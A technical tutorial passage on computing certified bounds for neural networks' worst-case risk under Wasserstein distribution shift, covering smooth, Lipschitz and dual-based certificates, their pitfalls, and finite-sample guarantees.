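A single budget lets the adversary use all of it where the loss is steepest, even if we know the shift is elsewhere. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the input space into regions and limits the transport cost of the mass starting in each one. The dual formula then has one multiplier per region instead of a single λ.

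Papagoudis and Boskos tested the idea by placing two fire stations in a long, narrow city, using 100 recorded incidents and three regions. To contain the true distribution with 70% confidence, the single W₁ ball needed a radius of 0.319, while the three local budgets were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. In 100 trials, the local budgets led to a lower true expected cost 93% of the time for one station and 68% for the other. The local budgets add up to 0.404, more than the single radius, so the advantage comes from how the budget is divided among the regions, not from a smaller total. They found the budgets by simulation, assuming a known family of distributions, and the method does not yet have a finite-sample guarantee.

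For a genuine shift, the local budgets can come from knowledge of what is changing. Let ρₖ limit E‖Z‖² over the inputs from region k, counting all other inputs as zero, and define Gₖ² as the same region's contribution to E‖∇f(X)‖². Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in each region gives a version of the smooth bound:

R ≤ E f(X) + Σ Gₖ√ρₖ + (β/2)·Σ ρₖ.

If the ρₖ add up to ε², this bound is never larger than the ordinary smooth bound. Suppose the hospital has two scanners, each contributing half of G² = 0.25, and replaces only one. With ε = 0.2, the single ball gives a bound of 0.305. Assigning the whole budget to images from the replaced scanner lowers it to 0.20 + 0.2 × √0.125 + 0.005 ≈ 0.276.

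## Computing the bound for a trained model

There are three ways to bound a trained network's worst-case risk. The smooth bound requires one gradient per test input and a proved value of β. The Lipschitz bound requires a proved value of L, which is computed from the network's weights, so it also covers networks whose loss has corners. Solving the dual formula numerically takes the most computation and can give the tightest bound, but an incomplete search gives a value that is too low. Below, P is the empirical distribution of the test inputs, so any allowance for sampling error must be added separately.

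### The smooth bound

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, so that dropout is off and no image's loss depends on the other images in its batch.
2. Compute the loss f(xᵢ) and the input gradient gᵢ at each test input xᵢ, as in the constant-shift check. If the software averages the loss over a batch of B images, multiply the gradients by B.
3. Average the losses, and let G be the square root of the average of ‖gᵢ‖².
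4. Prove a value of β.
5. The certificate is the mean loss plus εG + βε²/2.

If ε is a root-mean-square change per pixel, as it is for the hospital, we multiply each gradient by √d and any β measured in the unscaled Euclidean norm by d.

The first three steps need one forward and one backward pass through the network per image. The fourth is the hard one, because β has to hold at every possible input and not just at the test images. We can build it up layer by layer. If a function h has constants L_h and β_h, and g has L_g and β_g, then applying g after h gives

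L ≤ L_g·L_h and β ≤ β_g·L_h² + L_g·β_h.

The first term in β comes from the curvature of g after h has stretched distances, and the second comes from the curvature of h, which g magnifies. For outputs with several coordinates, β limits how fast the matrix of partial derivatives changes. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W, adds a constant and applies an activation function to each coordinate has L ≤ s₁‖W‖ and β ≤ s₂‖W‖r. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector, and r is the length of the longest row of W. The constants s₁ and s₂ are the largest slope and curvature of the activation function.

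Suppose a classifier has one hidden layer of softplus units, for which s₁ = 1 and s₂ = ¼, both weight matrices have spectral norm 2, and the rows of the first have length at most 1. The hidden layer then has L ≤ 2 and β ≤ ½. The linear output layer doubles these bounds to 4 and 1. Its outputs are the logits, one score per class. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. As a function of the logits, cross-entropy has L ≤ √2 and β ≤ ½. As a function of the input, the loss therefore has L ≤ 4√2 ≈ 5.7 and β ≤ ½ × 16 + √2 ≈ 9.4.

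Even for this small network with modest weights, the proved β is far above the ¼ assumed for the hospital's model. Each extra layer of norm 2 roughly quadruples it. If the hospital could prove only β = 10, its bound at ε = 0.2 would rise from 0.305 to 0.50. At ε = 0.08 the bound would rise only from 0.241 to 0.272, because the curvature term is proportional to the square of the budget.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, u), have no β because the slope of each unit jumps at u = 0. For any other network, the largest curvature computed at the test images is only a lower bound on β, because the curvature could be larger at inputs between those images.

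### The Lipschitz bound

L is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, times √2 for cross-entropy. This holds for any activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, such as ReLU, softplus or tanh. We need data only to compute the mean loss, to which we add Lε. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the product as quick to compute but typically loose. Power iteration, the usual method for estimating a spectral norm, approaches it from below, so a proof needs a full singular value decomposition or some other upper bound.

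The product overshoots the true constant for two reasons. One is that a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Ten such pairs in a row give a product of about a million when the true constant is 1.

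The product of the weight matrices' norms can also exceed L because some units are never active together. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so L = 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. A slope of 2 would require both units to be active at the same input, which never happens.

LipSDP, a method that Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes much of the first kind of slack. In the misaligned pair, put ReLU units between the two layers and change the first input coordinate by x. Let a be the resulting change in the first hidden unit. Because the ReLU slope is between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and 2x, so a(2x − a) ≥ 0. Now

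x² − a²/4 − ½·a(2x − a) = (x − a/2)² ≥ 0,

so a²/4 ≤ x². Since the next layer halves a, the output changes by at most the size of x. The same argument works for the second coordinate and proves L ≤ 1. LipSDP does this for a whole network. It gives each unit's inequality a non-negative weight and searches for the weights that prove the smallest L. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, which the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out in full.

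*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a version of LipSDP with a diagonal matrix of weights, because there are counterexamples to an earlier version with a full matrix. The program ignores biases, so it returns 2 for both ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which have the same network weights. This is the correct Lipschitz constant for the second function, but the first has a constant of 1 because its two units are never active together.

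The program grows with the depth of the network. A newer method, ECLipsE, works through the layers one at a time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

An exact calculation requires finding which combinations of ReLU units can be active together and which of those gives the steepest slope. With 100 units there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Many are impossible, but the general problem is NP-hard, and the exact algorithms that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists all take exponential time. A method called CLEVER gives a quick estimate by extrapolating from the gradient lengths at sampled points, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* notes that it gives no formal certificate.

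### Local constants and squared errors

Many tools bound the slope only within some radius r of each data point. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), for example, allows a separate range of slopes for every unit, and many of those ranges are narrow near a given image. Such a local bound is enough for the W∞ ball of radius r. In the W₂ ball, however, an adversary can move a few inputs much farther than ε, out of the region where the bound holds.

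For a bounded loss, we can pay for those inputs separately. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and Lᵢ is the constant within distance r of xᵢ. At most a fraction ε²/r² of the mass can move farther than r, and each unit of it adds at most M. Hence

R(ε) ≤ E f(X) + ε·(mean of Lᵢ²)^½ + Mε²/r².

If the root-mean-square Lᵢ is 0.6, r = 0.5, M = 5 and ε = 0.05, the rise is at most 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08.

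A squared error has no finite L when the prediction can be arbitrarily wrong, but the error itself often does. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, bound the worst case for losses of this form. If f = ψ² and ψ has Lipschitz constant K, the W₂ version is

R(ε) ≤ ( (E f(X))^½ + Kε )².

The bound, (√MSE + Kε)², follows from the triangle inequality for root-mean-square values. With a mean squared error of 0.25, K = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, it is (0.5 + 0.12)² ≈ 0.384. The Lipschitz constant K only has to hold for pairs of points where one is in the sample, so it can be smaller than the global constant.

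For large budgets, we can also tighten the bound when units saturate. The sigmoid has slope at most ¼, so changing its input by t changes its output by at most t/4. The exact maximum change is tanh(t/4), which stays below 1 because the output lies between 0 and 1. At t = 4 this is 0.76 instead of 1, and at t = 40 it is just under 1 instead of 10. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces each layer's straight-line bound with such a concave curve and composes the curves through the network. The resulting bound is valid for every Wasserstein order. At small budgets it is only slightly tighter than the straight-line bound, because the curve and the line nearly coincide for small t.

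### Tighter certificates for ReLU networks, and a faulty lower bound

*Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) examines when the Lipschitz bound is exact. A ReLU network is linear on each region where the same units are active. With Euclidean distance and cross-entropy loss, the paper's upper constant is √2 times the largest spectral norm of the network's slope matrix over all regions that actually occur. Using this constant removes both kinds of slack in the product of norms.

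They also prove a lower bound for the W₁ ball. As in the softplus example, the adversary sends a tiny fraction of the mass very far, here along a ray in an unbounded region. The two bounds are equal if the steepest region contains a ray in the steepest direction and that direction separates two classes as fast as possible. Le and colleagues plot such a case for a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Eight lines divide a plane into at most 37 regions, so an exhaustive search is easy. Only the upper bound carries over to the W₂ ball.

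For networks with smooth activations, they give the analogous upper bound, using the largest slope over all inputs. This bound is correct, but finding that slope is as hard as before. They also state a lower bound, E f(X) + ℓε for every ε > 0, where ℓ is the fastest rate at which any wrong logit can gain on the right one at any input. This is false in general. Suppose two classes have logits 0 and tanh x, and the first class is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(tanh x)), which never exceeds 1.32, but ℓ = 1, so the stated lower bound is above 10 at ε = 10. The bound also fails at small budgets, because the slope of this loss never exceeds 0.53 and the expected loss can therefore rise by at most 0.53ε. The proof refers back to the ReLU case, where the steep slope continues along a whole ray, whereas tanh x has slope 1 only at x = 0.

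Their result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, is only an upper bound. Each block of a transformer adds the output of an attention layer to its input, then does the same with a feed-forward layer. Each addition multiplies the bound by 1 plus the constant of the layer and its normalisation step. If those constants were all 1, one block would multiply the bound by 4, and 12 blocks would multiply it by about 17 million. A budget of one millionth would then give a bound of at least 17 on the rise in risk. But the attention constant grows like √n with the input size n, so the bound for H blocks grows like n^(H/2). For n = 100 and H = 12, that is 10¹².

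Le and colleagues attacked large networks but did not compute certificates for them. Their attack estimates how far each image is from being misclassified and uses the budget on the nearest images first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained to resist attacks was 95.5% accurate on clean images. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel, its accuracy fell to 85.0% when each image could move by at most the budget, 66.7% in the W₂ ball and 55.6% in the W₁ ball. The worst-case error in the W₂ ball is therefore at least 33%, and a certificate for the error rate would have to be above that.

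### Solving the dual numerically

Any λ ≥ 0 in the dual formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, λε² + E φ_λ(X). Most of the computation is finding φ_λ(x), the maximum over z of f(z) − λ‖z − x‖², for each test input x. If λ > β/2, this objective is strongly concave in z, so gradient ascent finds its unique maximum.

1. Choose λ > β/2. A good first value is β/2 + G/(2ε), the multiplier that gives the smooth bound.
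2. For each test input xᵢ, start at z = xᵢ and repeatedly replace z with xᵢ + ∇f(z)/(2λ). This is gradient ascent with step size 1/(2λ), and each step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most β/(2λ).
3. Record the value vᵢ = f(z) − λ‖z − xᵢ‖² and the remaining gradient hᵢ = ∇f(z) − 2λ(z − xᵢ).
4. Average vᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖²/(2(2λ − β)) over the inputs and add λε².
5. Repeat for other values of λ above β/2 and keep the smallest result.

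The correction in step 4 makes the result a certificate even though the ascent stops early, because a strongly concave function cannot rise above its value at a point where its gradient is hᵢ by more than the correction. With no ascent steps, the correction uses the gradient at xᵢ, and the first value of λ returns exactly the smooth bound.

Convergence can be very fast. In the softplus example with x = 2 and λ = 1.45, we know only that φ_λ(2) lies between 2.127 and 2.273 before any steps. One step narrows this range to between 2.2651 and 2.2654.

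The scan over λ is easy because the dual objective is convex in λ. Its slope is ε² minus the mean squared distance the inputs have moved, so λ should be raised when that mean exceeds ε² and lowered when it is below ε². Each run also gives the worst-case risk at one budget, exact except for a small error from stopping early. The budget is the root-mean-square distance moved, and the risk is the average loss at the moved inputs. A scan traces out the curve of R(ε) in this way. With 10,000 test images, 15 steps and 10 values of λ, it takes 1.5 million gradient evaluations, compared with 10,000 for G.

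A loose β limits how tight the dual bound can be. If the hospital can prove only β = 10, it must keep λ above 5. At ε = 0.2, the term λε² is then more than 0.20. The average of φ_λ is at least the mean loss of 0.20, so no certificate can be below 0.40, compared with the smooth bound of 0.50.

At the peak, the gain in loss is at least λ times the squared distance moved and at most L times the distance, so the peak lies within L/λ of xᵢ. It is therefore enough to prove that the curvature is below 2λ within that radius, rather than everywhere. With L = 2 and λ = 4, the radius is 0.5.

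### The origin of the method

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) introduced this approach to neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. They wanted to train networks to resist small perturbations, with a guarantee that earlier defences lacked. Computing the worst case at a prescribed budget is intractable for a deep network, so they fixed the penalty instead and accepted whatever budget resulted. They write γ for the penalty λ.

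Their ρ limits the mean squared distance, so it corresponds to ε², not ε. A budget of ε = 0.2 is therefore ρ = 0.04. Entering ρ = 0.2 instead gives a certificate for a budget of about ε = 0.45.

Sinha and colleagues' training algorithm draws a training example, uses gradient ascent to find its penalised worst-case version, and updates the network's parameters using the loss gradient at the altered example. They prove that if the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough to make the inner problem strongly concave, the algorithm approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The theory does not cover ReLU networks, for which they prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. They recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals u for positive u and eᵘ − 1 for negative u.

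The certificate is the sum of γρ, the average of φ_γ over the training sample, and an error term that shrinks like 1/√n with n examples. For bounded losses, it holds with high probability for all networks in the class, all penalties and all budgets at once, so it remains valid for the network that training selects. It is tightest at the budget that the training perturbations used. Sinha and colleagues warn that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots. They also give a version for a test sample, which has no error term but bounds only the worst case around that sample.

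The first experiment used points in the plane, labelled according to their distance from the origin. The certificate, without its error term, was almost tight near the budget used in training. The network learned a nearly symmetrical boundary with ELU units and a less regular one with ReLU units.

The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network with three convolutional layers of ELU units. The penalty was 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, or about 0.37. Every training method tested reached at least 99% accuracy on clean images, so robust training reduced clean accuracy little, if at all. Against small attacks, the robustly trained network made fewer errors than networks trained with competing defences. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Training took 5–10 times as long as ordinary training, similar to other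 forms of adversarial training.

The advantage disappeared for larger perturbations. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images, and they describe their method in this case as a heuristic, like the competing methods. It did worse than those methods against large attacks, especially attacks that limited the change in each pixel instead of the Euclidean distance.

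They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, in trials capped at 400 steps. The ordinary and robust controllers both lasted about 400 steps in the original simulation. With a heavier pole, the ordinary one averaged 150 steps and the robust one 334. With stronger gravity, the averages were 190 and 399. This experiment tested the training method, and they reported no certificate with the results.

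*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) objects that the certificate is hard to use in practice and that Sinha and colleagues had to choose some settings heuristically. For example, they set the MNIST penalty as a multiple of the average image length rather than deriving it from a proved bound on curvature.

### Why checking concavity at the data points is not enough

Sinha and colleagues suggest verifying concavity approximately, by computing the matrix of second derivatives at each training point. Even if every point passes, this does not prove that gradient ascent found the global maximum, because the function may be concave near the data point and have a higher peak farther away.

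Suppose every input is at 0 and the loss is f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(z − 1))), which is almost 0 until z approaches 1 and then climbs steeply to 1. Confident classifiers often behave like this, with a loss that is flat around typical images and rises sharply at the decision boundary. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the concavity check passes at 0 and gradient ascent barely moves, because the loss has almost no slope or curvature there. The computed bound is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0 = 0.125. But an adversary can move a fifth of the inputs to 1.118, which uses exactly the budget, and raise the mean loss to 0.18, so 0.125 is not an upper bound. The β of this loss is about 38, so proving concavity from global curvature would require λ above 19.

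Missing the highest peak always makes the computed φ_λ too small, and so the supposed certificate too low. Starting the ascent from several random points makes a miss less likely but does not rule it out. Branch-and-bound solvers can rule it out by proving that no better point exists anywhere in the input space. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026) point out in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that these inner problems are NP-hard in general, even when the loss is convex in the input, and they recommend standard global solvers only for moderate dimensions. An image with thousands of pixels has far more dimensions than that.

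### Entropy-regularised methods

Some recent methods avoid the inner maximisation by replacing it with a smooth average. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, draw random points around each data point from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With squared Euclidean cost, they replace φ_λ(x) with

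τ·log E exp( (f(x + σξ) − λ‖σξ‖²)/τ ),

where ξ is standard normal and τ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. The exponential gives most of the weight to the points with the highest penalised loss, and as τ goes to zero the expression approaches the maximum. It is differentiable, needs no concavity in the input and suits stochastic gradient methods, which is what Villuendas and colleagues want for training decisions such as traffic routes.

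For a certificate, though, the smoothing is a problem because an average of this kind never exceeds the maximum, and estimating it from finitely many random points lowers it further on average. The gap can be large even for a linear loss. If the slope has length 0.5 and λ = 1.25, the exact rise φ_λ(x) − f(x) is 0.05. With σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.01, the smoothed version is 0.033 in one dimension and about −37 in 3,072 dimensions, because random moves in thousands of directions that don't affect the loss all incur the penalty. The offset is the same for every linear loss, so it does no harm when comparing models in training, but it can make a certified bound too low.

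Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Villuendas and colleagues calculate that for a network-design problem with 350 possible links, 100 data points and 10 random draws per point, each step would involve about 122 million random numbers, so they use small random batches of the data instead.

*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. This term favours plans that spread mass out, so the worst-case distribution sends each data point's mass to a cloud around it instead of to a single point. Wang samples from the cloud with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with random noise added at every step. Without the noise, it reduces to the ascent that Sinha and colleagues use.

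The noise lets the sampler escape from local peaks, and Wang proves convergence without strong concavity. For a bounded loss, however, the constant that governs the convergence speed contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the range of the loss grows. At the settings Wang uses to display altered images, a loss range of 5 would make this factor e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. In tests on MNIST, networks trained this way withstood attacks better than those trained with the Wasserstein version. On CIFAR-10, a small amount of regularisation helped, but a setting of 1 reduced accuracy on clean images to 10%, no better than guessing.

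Samples from such a method can still serve as a stress test, with the root-mean-square distance they moved as the budget.

### A checklist for the computed numbers

A report that quotes a bound should label each input as rigorous or heuristic. If any input is heuristic, so is the bound. For example, a smooth bound that uses a guessed β is not a certificate, even if G was measured carefully.

| Number | Status | What to check |
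|---|---|---|
| Mean loss and G over the test inputs | exact for the sample, estimated for the population | evaluation mode, batch scaling, units of distance |
| β from layer-by-layer bounds | proved | smooth activations throughout; spectral norms bounded from above |
| L from norm products, diagonal LipSDP or ECLipsE | proved | the factor for the loss itself, such as √2 for cross-entropy |
| L within a radius of each input | proved within that radius | a separate allowance for inputs that move farther |
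| β or L from the largest value at sampled inputs, including CLEVER | heuristic, may be too low | whether a proved value is affordable |
| Dual value with λ > β/2 for a proved β | proved | the correction for stopping the ascent early |
| Dual value with concavity checked only at data points | heuristic, may be too low | other starting points, or a local curvature proof |
| Entropy-smoothed dual value | approximation, below the exact dual value | the number of dimensions and the amount of smoothing |
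| Average loss after moving the inputs within the budget | proved lower bound for the sample | ε² and not ε as the limit on mean squared distance; moved inputs possible |

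## Allowing for a finite sample

The certificates computed so far treat the test sample as if it were the whole population. But P is unknown, and we have only n independent inputs from it, with empirical distribution Pₙ. The risk after a shift can differ from the sample's both because Pₙ differs from P and because P differs from the new distribution Q. More data reduces only the first difference. We have to set the budget ε for the second using past shifts or a pilot sample.

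The triangle inequality joins the two. If W₂(Pₙ, P) ≤ rₙ and W₂(P, Q) ≤ ε, then

W₂(Pₙ, Q) ≤ rₙ + ε.

The worst-case risk over the ball of radius rₙ + ε around the sample is therefore at least the risk under Q. The difficulty is finding an rₙ small enough to be useful.

### A ball wide enough to contain the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose a radius large enough for the ball around the sample to contain P with high probability. They relied on a theorem that Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved for every Wasserstein order. For W₂ it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

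W₂(Pₙ, P) ≤ ( log(C/δ)/(cn) )^(1/max(4, d)),

provided n is large enough for the right-hand side to be at most 1. In exactly four dimensions there is an extra logarithm. The theorem requires E exp(γ‖X‖ᵃ) to be finite for some γ > 0 and some a > 2, which is true of all bounded data. Normal data narrowly miss this condition, but satisfy another one with a slightly weaker bound. A finite moment of order above 4 is also enough, though the probability of failure then falls more slowly as n grows. The constants C and c depend on the dimension and on the moments of P, and Fournier and Guillin give no values for them.

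Leaving the constants aside, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d) in more than four dimensions.

| Dimension d | Factor at n = 10,000 | Factor at n = 1,000,000 | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 16 times |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.87 | about 10³⁰ times |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | 0.996 | about 10⁹²⁵ times |

A better proof could not remove this dependence on d, because the sample really is that far from P. Suppose P is uniform on a ball of diameter 1 in 100 dimensions. The points within 0.4 of any one data point fill at most 0.8¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, or about 2 parts in 10 billion. A million data points leave at least 99.98% of the volume more than 0.4 away from all of them, so W₂(Pₙ, P) is at least 0.4 for any sample. A single point at the centre of the ball is 0.495 from P, so using a million points instead reduces the distance by less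 than 0.1.

Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, gives bounds with explicit constants. For data in a set of diameter 1 in 100 dimensions, the root-mean-square value of W₂(Pₙ, P) is at most 4.47·n^(−1/100). With a million points this bound is about 3.9, which is useless because W₂ cannot exceed 1 here. In two dimensions, the bound for a million points is 0.064. Allowing for random variation between samples raises this to a 95% radius of 0.073, which is small enough to use. Fournier also cites work in which the rate depends on the dimension of the surface that the data lie on, which for images may be far below the number of pixels. To use such a result in a certificate, we would need to know that dimension.

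If the hospital had to add a sampling radius of 0.4 to its budget of 0.2, its smooth bound would rise from 0.305 to 0.545.

The exponent of ¼ in low dimensions has a different cause. Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and n = 10,000. The fraction of the sample at 1 typically differs from ½ by about 0.005. Correcting this means moving 0.005 of the mass a distance of 1, so W₂(Pₙ, P) is √0.005 ≈ 0.07. But the sample average of any loss f is off by only 0.005 times the difference between f(0) and f(1). A ball that contains P protects against the sampling error of every loss function, although we usually care about only one.

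### A fixed model and fresh test data

The smooth bound, E f(X) + εG + βε²/2, depends on P only through two averages, E f(X) and E‖∇f(X)‖². If the model was finished before anyone looked at the test data, we can estimate both averages from the test sample and bound the error with ordinary concentration inequalities, without having to cover the whole distribution.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of n independent values between 0 and M exceeds their sample mean by more than M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.012. The margin does not depend on the dimension of the input, such as the number of pixels in an image.

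To bound both averages with 95% confidence, we can allow each a failure probability of 2.5%, which raises the error for the loss to 0.0136. The squared gradient lies between 0 and L², so its error is L² times as large. Suppose the hospital has proved that L ≤ 2. Its sample value of G² is 0.25, so the upper limit is 0.25 + 4 × 0.0136 ≈ 0.304, and G is at most 0.552. At ε = 0.2 the bound becomes

0.2136 + 0.2 × 0.552 + 0.005 ≈ 0.329,

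compared with 0.305 for the sample alone.

The dual formula gives a smaller correction. If the loss stays between 0 and 1 on all possible images, so does φ_λ, because moving an image can't take its loss above 1 and staying put costs nothing. For a multiplier λ chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly to the average of φ_λ:

R(ε) ≤ λε² + (sample average of φ_λ) + 0.012.

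We can replace the sample average with any upper bound on it, including the one from Taylor's inequality that led to the smooth bound. With λ = 1.375, the multiplier for G = 0.5, the hospital's certificate is 0.305 + 0.012 = 0.317, and computing it no longer requires a value for L. The multiplier has to come from other data or from a guess, but the guess can be rough, since setting λ as if G were 0.4 raises the certificate by only 0.0025. Trying ten multipliers and keeping the best result raises the sampling error from 0.012 to 0.016.

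Hoeffding's inequality assumes the largest variance that the range allows. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance instead, which reduces the error from 0.012 to 0.005 for losses with a standard deviation of 0.15. Both inequalities assume independent inputs. If the 10,000 images come in groups of four from 2,500 patients, the hospital should average each patient's values and use n = 2,500, which doubles the Hoeffding error.

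For unbounded losses, Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bounds the sampling error in terms of G. If the loss is β-smooth, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

E f(X) ≤ (sample average of f) + G·√(τt/n) + βτt/n.

This has the same form as a smooth bound with a budget of √(τt/n), so a loss that is sensitive to small shifts may also need more data. The constant τ comes from assuming that P satisfies the transportation-information inequality T₂(τ), which requires W₂(Q, P)² to be at most τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, for every Q. A standard normal distribution satisfies it with τ = 2 in any dimension. In the softplus example with n = 10,000, the 95% error is about 0.0134.

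Distributions with separate clusters violate this assumption. Moving a small fraction η of the mass between two equal clusters gives a divergence of about 2η², but a squared W₂ distance proportional to η, so for any fixed τ the assumption fails once η is small enough. A hospital whose two machines produce clearly different images could not rely on Gao's bound, although Hoeffding's inequality would still apply.

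### Why the training data will not do

All of this fails if the same data also trained the model. Hoeffding's inequality requires a function chosen before seeing the data, and searching for the lowest sample loss brings back the optimizer's curse, so the average loss comes out too low. The gradient average has the same problem. A flexible enough network could have zero loss and zero gradient at every training image and a loss of 1 on almost all others, so both averages would be zero even though the true risk was close to 1.

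If the hospital uses the test images to choose among K finished models, it can account for the choice by dividing the failure probability by K. With n = 10,000, the error grows only from 0.012 for one model to 0.022 for a thousand and 0.029 for a million. Training a network involves a far larger search, because ten million 16-bit parameters allow 2^160,000,000 different networks. The same formula then gives an error of about 74, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

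The ball that contains P avoids this weakness, because whether W₂(Pₙ, P) ≤ rₙ doesn't depend on the loss. The guarantee therefore holds for every model at once, including one trained on the sample. The theorems in the next part are meant to keep this advantage for a restricted class of losses, with a much smaller radius.

### Smaller balls for a class of losses

For linear losses, the radius can be much smaller than the ball needs to contain the true distribution P. Let X be standard normal in 100 dimensions, let n = 10,000, and let the loss be a·x with ‖a‖ = 1. The worst-case risk over a ball of radius r around the sample is the sample average plus r. For one fixed a, r = 0.016 is enough for the worst-case risk to exceed the true risk with 95% confidence. For this to hold for every a at once, r has to be at least the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, which is below 0.112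 in 95% of samples. A ball that contains P needs a radius of more than 6.5. The first two radii shrink like 1/√n.

Gao extends this to general classes of losses. For a class with k adjustable parameters, the radius is of order √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the true risk of every loss in the class is then at most the worst-case risk over the ball plus a remainder. In the W₂ version, the remainder is of order k/n. This version requires β-smooth losses, T₂(τ), and losses and gradients that change smoothly with the parameters. The exponent no longer depends on the dimension of the data, but the radius now grows with the number of parameters. For a network with ten million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(k/n) is about 13. Gao also gives versions that sometimes avoid the dependence on k by using local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the less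 steep losses in a class can match random signs.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove the separate error term in Sinha and colleagues' certificate. Their guarantee is exact, meaning that the worst-case risk computed from the sample is itself the upper bound.

The idea of the proof is to convert sampling error into radius, using the dual formula. Write R̂(r) for the worst-case risk over the ball of radius r around the sample:

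R̂(r) = min over λ of { λr² + sample average of φ_λ }.

Suppose the best λ is never below some λ₀ > 0, and the sample average of φ_λ is never more than η below its true mean. Since η ≤ λη/λ₀, we can subtract the error from r² instead of from the risk:

R̂(r) ≥ min over λ of { λ(r² − η/λ₀) + E φ_λ(X) } ≥ R( √(r² − η/λ₀) ).

The worst-case risk around the sample is thus at least the worst-case risk around P with a slightly smaller radius. For small r, the best λ is about G/(2r), so the reduction η/λ₀ is about 2ηr/G. If G is close to zero, widening the ball raises the worst-case risk too little to make up for the sampling error. This is why Azizian and colleagues assume that E‖∇f(X)‖² stays above a positive constant for every f in the class.

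Their theorem covers shifted test data directly. With high probability, for every f in the class, R̂(r) is at least the risk under any Q with

W₂(P, Q)² ≤ r(r − rₙ),

where rₙ is of order 1/√n. (Their W₂ has a factor of ½ inside the square root, so their radii are smaller than these by a factor of √2.) This is better than adding the two budgets. With rₙ = 0.05 and a shift of ε = 0.2, a radius of 0.227 is enough, whereas the triangle inequality asks for 0.25. Azizian and colleagues also prove that R̂(r) is at most the worst-case risk around P with squared radius r(r + rₙ), so the price of exactness is small when n is large.

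The conditions are strict. The possible inputs must form a closed, bounded and convex set, with P supported away from its edge. The losses must be twice differentiable, with uniform bounds on their size and derivatives, which allows networks with smooth activations but not ReLU networks. If the losses also meet a further condition on their behaviour near their maxima, the theorem holds for radii below about half of a critical radius, at which the adversary can move every input to a maximum of some loss in the class. Without that condition, it holds for radii below some positive constant of unstated size. For the entropy-regularised problem, the result bounds a smoothed version of the true risk.

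Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the smoothness requirement. They allow any continuous transport cost on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any suitably limited class of continuous losses, including those from ReLU networks. Their radius, A/√n for a constant A, limits the transport cost itself. When that cost is squared distance, the W₂ radius is the square root of A/√n, which shrinks only like n^(−1/4). To cover a shift of ε as well, the squared radius has to be ε² + A/√n.

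They also write out the constants that the order notation omits. The constant A depends on the largest loss, on Dudley's entropy (a measure of the size of the class), and on λ_low, a lower limit on the best multiplier like λ₀ above. If all three equal 1, A is about 293 at 95% confidence. With a critical cost of 1, the theorem then applies from about 2.6 million samples, where the W₂ radius is 0.43. If λ_low is 0.1 instead, the threshold rises to about 2.4 billion samples.

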